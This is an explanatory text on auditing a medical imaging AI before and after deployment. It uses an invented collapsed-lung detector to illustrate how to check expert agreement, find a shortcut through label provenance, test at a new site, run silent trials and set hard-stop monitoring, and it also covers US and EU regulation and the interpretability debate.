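It helps to have at least two experts judge the same cases separately and to measure how well they agree. The percentage of matching answers can be misleading. Suppose two biologists review 100 predictions and each rejects 10. They both reject 4 and both accept 84, so they agree on 88%. But two people who each rejected 10% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

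κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The biologists' kappa is low because they agreed on only 4 of the 16 predictions that at least one of them rejected. They would need to find out why they differ before using their verdicts to grade a model. They may be applying different standards, or the evidence may be too thin for anyone to decide.

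### Judging before seeing the answer

Before they see the model's output, experts should record their judgments and the rules they expect the output to obey, so that they don't excuse violations afterwards.

An expert who is less accurate than a model can still help find its errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 90 right. An expert who answers them without seeing the model's answers is right 80% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the model's. She would disagree with 8 of the model's 10 wrong answers and 18 of its 90 correct ones. Using her answer in all 26 cases would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%, but investigating those cases would uncover 8 of the model's 10 errors.

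Suppose the expert sees the model's answer first and drops half of her objections. Then 13 conflicts remain, and they contain only 4 of the errors. If she and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the conflicts will include even fewer errors.

Recording a doctor's first judgment lets researchers count how often she changes it for the worse, though it doesn't prevent those changes. In the ear study, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's answer, but changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's original diagnosis, so following its advice can't explain the change. Without a record of the first diagnoses, researchers might have attributed all 46 errors to the AI.

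According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests further safeguards, including showing the probability of each output and making sure that users feel accountable for their own decisions.

Settling a disagreement between an expert and a network takes evidence that neither has already used, such as a laboratory test, the patient's later course or an experiment with an altered image. Either side may be right. In the case of the enzyme network, experiments supported the network's prediction about the algal protein but the specialists' judgment about YciO.

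## Deciding whether a model is fit to deploy

A hospital has to decide whether to deploy a model before its experts and the model agree about every case. That decision is easier to defend if the staff have written down, before seeing any results, who will check what and which result would stop the deployment.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) divides this work into five stages: defining the model's purpose, mapping what could go wrong, collecting documents and data, testing, and deciding what to do about the results. The procedure below follows roughly the same order and continues once the model is in daily use.

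| Step | Who does it | What would stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision the model will serve | Senior doctor, with the developer | Nobody can say what staff would do differently |
| 2. Trace how the data and labels arose | Developer, radiographer, radiologist | The labels record the wrong thing and nobody can correct them |
| 3. List suspect cues and forbidden behaviours | Radiologists, radiographers, nurses | Nobody can test for the most dangerous item |
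| 4. Run the tests | Data scientist | The model breaks a limit set in advance |
| 5. Review sampled outputs | Two radiologists, working separately | Dangerous errors share a cause and a larger sample confirms it |
| 6. Test at the new site | Hospital's data scientist | The model breaks a limit on the hospital's own X-rays |
| 7. Run silently beside current practice | IT staff, radiologists | The model breaks a limit on live data, or too many X-rays get no score |
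| 8. Monitor after release | A named radiologist | Misses reach a number fixed in advance |

### A collapsed-lung detector

Suppose a company offers a hospital a network that detects collapsed lungs. All the figures for this detector are invented. The hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day, and radiologists read them in order of arrival, usually about three hours after they are taken. The detector would move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue.

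The decision is therefore which X-ray to read first. About ten of the day's X-rays show a chest drain, but those patients are already being treated, so reading their X-rays sooner gains little. About one X-ray a day shows an untreated collapsed lung. The senior radiologist requires the detector to catch at least 85% of untreated collapsed lungs and to raise false alarms on no more than 5% of X-rays that show neither a collapsed lung nor a drain, or about nine false alarms a day.

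The company then explains that a program produced its labels by searching radiologists' reports for mentions of a collapsed lung. The company's radiologist re-reads 100 training X-rays that were labeled positive and show a drain, and finds that the lung has fully re-expanded in 20 of them. Those reports mentioned the collapse only because it was the reason for the drain. A test with labels produced the same way would count the same mistake as correct, so two radiologists relabel the 2,000 held-out X-rays and record which ones show a drain.

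Companies rarely share their training data. Liu and colleagues consider access to it a low priority for an audit, partly because a model's errors on its training data reveal little about its errors in use. They ask instead for a way to run new cases through the model and for a datasheet that describes how the developer collected, processed and labelled the data.

For the third step, the staff list cues such as drains, heart-monitor wires, the portable X-ray machine and skin folds, which can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. They also agree on what the model must not do. For example, it must not raise the score of a healthy X-ray by more than 0.05 when a drain is added to the image.

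Liu and colleagues suggest ranking risks by severity and frequency to decide what to test first. In their example, an audit of a hip fracture detector, both ran from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. The hospital might multiply the two scores. A missed untreated collapse with severity 4 and frequency 3 would score 12, and a false alarm with severity 1 and frequency 4 would score 4. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such a score as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it.

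The data scientist then runs the test:

| Held-out X-rays | Number | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 160 | 152 (95%) |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 1,700 | 68 (4%) |

Overall, the detector catches 176 of 200 collapsed lungs, or 88%, so it would pass if the hospital looked only at the pooled result. But it catches only 60% of the untreated ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 74%, so chance probably doesn't explain the low rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar gap in a real network.

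The third row suggests the reason, since the detector flags most healthy lungs that have a drain. To check, the data scientist adds a drain to 100 X-rays of healthy lungs. The average score rises from 0.10 to 0.45, but by only 0.02 when she adds a wire of the same size instead. The detector has failed to meet a performance limit and has shown a forbidden behaviour, so the release stops.

### Choosing a response to the fault

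The easiest response is to lower the score at which the detector flags an X-ray. The table shows invented results for this change and two others on the same test.

| Version | Caught, drain | Caught, no drain | False alarms a day, no drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 60% | 8 |
| Lower threshold | 99% | 85% | 38 |
| Edited to ignore drains | 70% | 60% | 8 |
| Retrained on better data | 91% | 90% | 9 |

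The lower threshold catches enough untreated patients but produces four times as many false alarms as the hospital allows.

Editing the network makes it look much fairer by shrinking the gap between the groups from 35 percentage points to 10. But the untreated patients gain nothing, since their X-rays had no drain to ignore. Pahde and colleagues similarly warn that editing may remove a bad strategy without encouraging a good one. The relevant evidence is therefore better performance in the group that was doing badly. Pahde and colleagues also found, with digestive images, that editing can remove useful information and reduce accuracy on clean images. They avoided this loss by applying the edit only when the network seemed to detect the added timestamp.

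If the company corrected the labels, it would no longer be training the network to call re-expanded lungs collapsed. A second reader needs to confirm the new labels. But even with perfect labels, the drain would still be a useful shortcut for the network, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in this collection come with one.

The company also needs more examples without drains. A radiologist points out that most patients with a drain had an X-ray before they got it, and the company finds 3,000 of these earlier X-rays in its partners' archives. New data can introduce new cues, as the COVID-19 collections did. If most of the earlier X-rays came from emergency departments, the network could learn to recognise those departments' machines. The company therefore collects healthy X-rays from the same departments and weeks, and checks the results separately for each department.

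The corrected labels and extra X-rays have no effect until the company retrains the network. Pahde and colleagues note that full retraining requires the whole training set and can take too many resources to repeat after every fault. The retrained network may also rely on a different cue, so the company has to repeat all the earlier tests.

The retrained detector catches 36 of the 40 untreated collapses, but the confidence interval runs from 77% to 96%, and the company has already used these X-rays to choose between versions. On fresh X-rays from 200 untreated patients, it catches 180 of the collapses. The interval now runs from just over 85% to 93%, and the detector moves on to the next step.

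The original version worked well only for patients with drains, whose place in the queue hardly matters, so narrowing its permitted use would not have made it fit to deploy. Narrowing makes more sense when the model often fails on a small group that staff can recognise before using it. In the hip fracture audit, the error rate was 50% for patients with abnormal bones or joints and 2.5% overall. Liu and colleagues suggest excluding patients with deformities if further monitoring confirms the problem, but they worry that exclusions could leave some groups with worse care.

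A hospital can also keep a faulty model and add more human checking. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a person review the outputs a model is unsure about. That would help little with the original detector, which could give a collapsed lung the same low score as a healthy one, so the missed collapse would not be marked as uncertain.

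If no version meets the limits, the hospital should reject the detector unless it can show that the limits were wrong. A patient whom the detector misses waits about as long as before, provided nobody treats an unflagged X-ray as clear. A detector that catches 80% of cases might therefore still do more good than harm. To justify lowering the limit, rather than merely excuse a failure, the hospital would first need to measure how long untreated patients wait now and what happens to them.

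### Expert review and the hospital's own X-rays

In the fifth step, two radiologists review all 20 collapses that the retrained detector missed, along with 40 false alarms and 40 correct results. They record their own diagnoses before seeing the detector's. Liu and colleagues recommend looking for features the errors share and for surprising errors, such as missing a very obvious fracture.

Nine of the 20 misses are in patients with severe emphysema, which leaves large pockets of air in the lungs. The 200 untreated patients included 30 with this condition, so the detector missed 30% of them. But the group is small, and the radiologists found it by looking at the errors, so they test the detector on X-rays from another 100 such patients. It catches 86. The release can continue, but the hospital will count these patients separately from then on.

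All the tests so far used X-rays from the company's partner hospitals. The buyer now collects its own past X-rays from 400 untreated patients and divides them in half. On the first half, the AUC is as high as before, but the detector catches only 75% of the collapses. The buyer's machines produce slightly darker images, which lowers all the scores, and many collapses now fall below the threshold.

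The AUC doesn't reveal this because it depends only on how the scores rank the patients, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) reports that the audit of the hip fracture detector also found lower sensitivity at the threshold chosen in advance. The company and the hospital use the first 200 patients to choose a new threshold. They then check it on the other 200, where the detector catches 182 (91%) and stays within the limit for false alarms.

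Experience with a widely used sepsis model from the health software company Epic shows why a hospital should do its own test. Zhu and colleagues write that the model missed many cases and raised too many false alarms when researchers tested it independently. They attribute this largely to training on past billing codes rather than on when sepsis began by clinical criteria. If they are right, checking where the training labels came from could have revealed the problem before any hospital ran the model.

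### Running the model in silence

In a silent trial, the model processes each new case as it arrives, but the people treating the patient never see the result. The hospital runs the detector this way for eight weeks, on 11,200 X-rays.

The detector flags 49 of 56 untreated collapses and misses 3. The other 4 are never scored, because one model of portable machine sends files in a format the program rejects. About 5% of all X-rays go unscored for this reason. Such failures are easy to overlook in a test on past images, because somebody has usually removed the unusable files. Zhu and colleagues give the real example of a Google programme in Thailand for detecting diabetic eye disease, which failed partly because its software couldn't handle low-quality images.

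If the hospital counts unscored patients as misses, the detector caught 88%. The IT staff correct the file format and run the trial for two more weeks to confirm that the problem is gone.

The trial also gives a better estimate of the benefit. Ward doctors had noticed 15 of the 49 flagged collapses before a radiologist read the X-ray. The remaining 34 patients, about four a week, could have had their X-rays read within 20 minutes instead of three hours. The detector also raised about 500 false alarms over the eight weeks. The radiologists think the faster readings are worth it because a false alarm only moves an X-ray up the queue, but they might not think so if every alarm interrupted a surgeon.

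A silent trial can't show how doctors will respond to the flags. They might read unflagged X-rays less carefully, for example, because of automation bias. The hospital therefore starts live use on one shift and compares the radiologists' misses with those on other shifts.

### Monitoring and the hard stop

Liu and colleagues recommend a "hard stop" threshold, a minimum level of performance below which staff immediately take the model out of use. Agreeing on it beforehand avoids an argument when the results are bad.

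The hospital will stop using the detector if it misses 9 or more of the last 30 untreated collapses, about a month's worth. If the detector still catches 90% of collapses, the chance of stopping it by mistake is about 0.2% in any month. If its catch rate has fallen to 60%, the chance of stopping it is 91%. If the rate has fallen to 75%, the chance is only about one in three, so the hospital also checks the yearly total to detect a slower decline.

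This rule works only if somebody finds the misses. Re-reading random unflagged X-rays is a poor way to find them, because only about one in 1,800 would show a missed collapse. A radiologist who re-read 100 a month would typically need a year and a half to find one. She could instead look up every patient who received a chest drain within two days of an unflagged X-ray. Liu and colleagues suggest similar sources, such as adverse event reports and user feedback, and caution that labels from these sources are imperfect.

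The hospital should also repeat its tests when something changes, such as the X-ray machines, the type of drain or the detector itself. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting an error even if staff caught it in time, because another hospital using the same model may not have the same safeguards.

### Legal duties and advice

The audit by Liu and colleagues and the main reporting standards are professional advice, although a journal may insist on the standards. SPIRIT-AI covers the plans for clinical trials of AI, and CONSORT-AI covers their results. Liu and colleagues note that both require an analysis of errors. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, covers studies that develop or test prediction models. These standards can help a hospital find out where the labels came from or which patients the test included. They don't set a minimum level of performance, so a complete report can still describe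 a bad model.

In the United States, a company generally needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device like the collapsed-lung detector. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) explains that some decision-support software for doctors may fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. That exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

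The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what a company should send the agency, with chapters on data, validation and monitoring. It is a draft, and the FDA uses "should" in its guidance to mean recommended, not required. Separate rules make it a legal duty to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing the draft is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

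The draft recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, and gives race, ethnicity, sex and age as examples. A company that split its results only by those four would not have found the problem with drains, so it still needs a radiologist's list of subgroups to check.

Retraining may also require new legal permission, because it changes the device. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a company can have planned changes reviewed in advance. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), changes covered by the plan don't each need a new application, but some modifications still do. A plan for the detector might allow retraining on new X-rays, with the tests and limits fixed beforehand. It probably wouldn't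 allow the company to start selling the detector as a replacement for the radiologist.

In August 2026, the FDA also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Because nobody can test every possible question, the FDA is considering testing these devices partly the way hospitals assess clinicians, by their competence at the tasks that matter. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists silent trials, which the FDA calls "shadow deployment", among the proposed ways to confirm that a device works in practice. The FDA has invited comments on its discussion paper, which imposes no duties.

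Under Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, training and test data for high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also examine where the data came from, how people labelled it, what it is supposed to measure and how it might be biased. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them, and it mentions automation bias.

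Developers don't have to meet these requirements yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. European medical-device law applies in the meantime.

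Article 10 would give the company a legal reason to examine its labels, but finding the errors would still take someone who knows that a report can mention a collapsed lung that has already re-expanded. Warning doctors about automation bias may satisfy part of Article 14 without making them much better at resisting that bias.

### Must a high-stakes model be interpretable?

Some researchers think hospitals should avoid black-box models whenever possible. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that an explanation added afterwards can misrepresent what the model computes, and that an interpretable model is often about as accurate on data with meaningful, named features. She suggests not using black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

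In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share her distrust of such explanations but, unlike her, conclude that hospitals should rely on thorough testing in different populations. They argue that current explanation methods can't assure a doctor that an individual prediction is right, though they think explanations can help developers look for faults.

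Later experiments support the doubts that both papers raise. Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps highlighted hospital tags their networks ignored, and heat maps did not significantly improve neurosurgeons' accuracy when they read brain scans with AI help. Neither result shows that interpretable models are safer, because both concern explanations of black-box models.

The pneumonia records are better evidence for Rudin's position. The additive model was roughly as accurate as the old neural networks, and doctors could see the asthma effect in its curves. Testing on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. A hospital that uses a table of medical facts should therefore try an interpretable model first. It should ask anyone proposing a black box to show a worthwhile gain on external data, and it should still test either kind of model.

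The case for testing is stronger for the collapsed-lung detector. Curves like the additive model's don't suit X-rays. Some networks compare parts of an image with stored examples, which makes them easier to inspect, but a person still has to judge what each pair of patches has in common. The hospital also has a fairly trustworthy label, because a radiologist can usually see whether a lung has collapsed. Testing works much less well when treatment affects the label and nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment.

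### When expert time is short

Relabelling 2,000 X-rays takes each radiologist about 33 hours at one minute per image, and few hospitals can spare that much time. But the most important result is how many untreated collapses the detector catches, and a radiologist can measure that by checking only the 200 X-rays with a positive label, which takes a little over three hours. She might miss collapses that the original reports never mentioned, but she would still find the gap in the detector's performance between patients with and without drains.

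Stating the decision and listing the cues should take an afternoon. These should be the last steps to drop if time is short, because without them nobody would know to look for drains. After that, the expert's time is best spent on the group the decision concerns and on a sample of the worst errors. Liu and colleagues suggest using the risk ranking to choose which X-rays to label further.

Several other checks need little expert time. A data scientist can compare the detector with a simple baseline, split the results by facts already in the records, and measure how well each fact predicts the label. The silent trial also needs little extra expert time, because radiologists read those X-rays anyway. It takes time from the IT staff, but a radiologist has to settle only the cases where the detector disagrees with her colleagues' reports.

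With so little time, the hospital could skip reading heat maps unless the tests show a gap that nobody can explain. It could also use a second reader only for X-rays that the first finds doubtful. If it doesn't have time even for the check on untreated patients, it has no basis for switching the detector on, however good the pooled score is.
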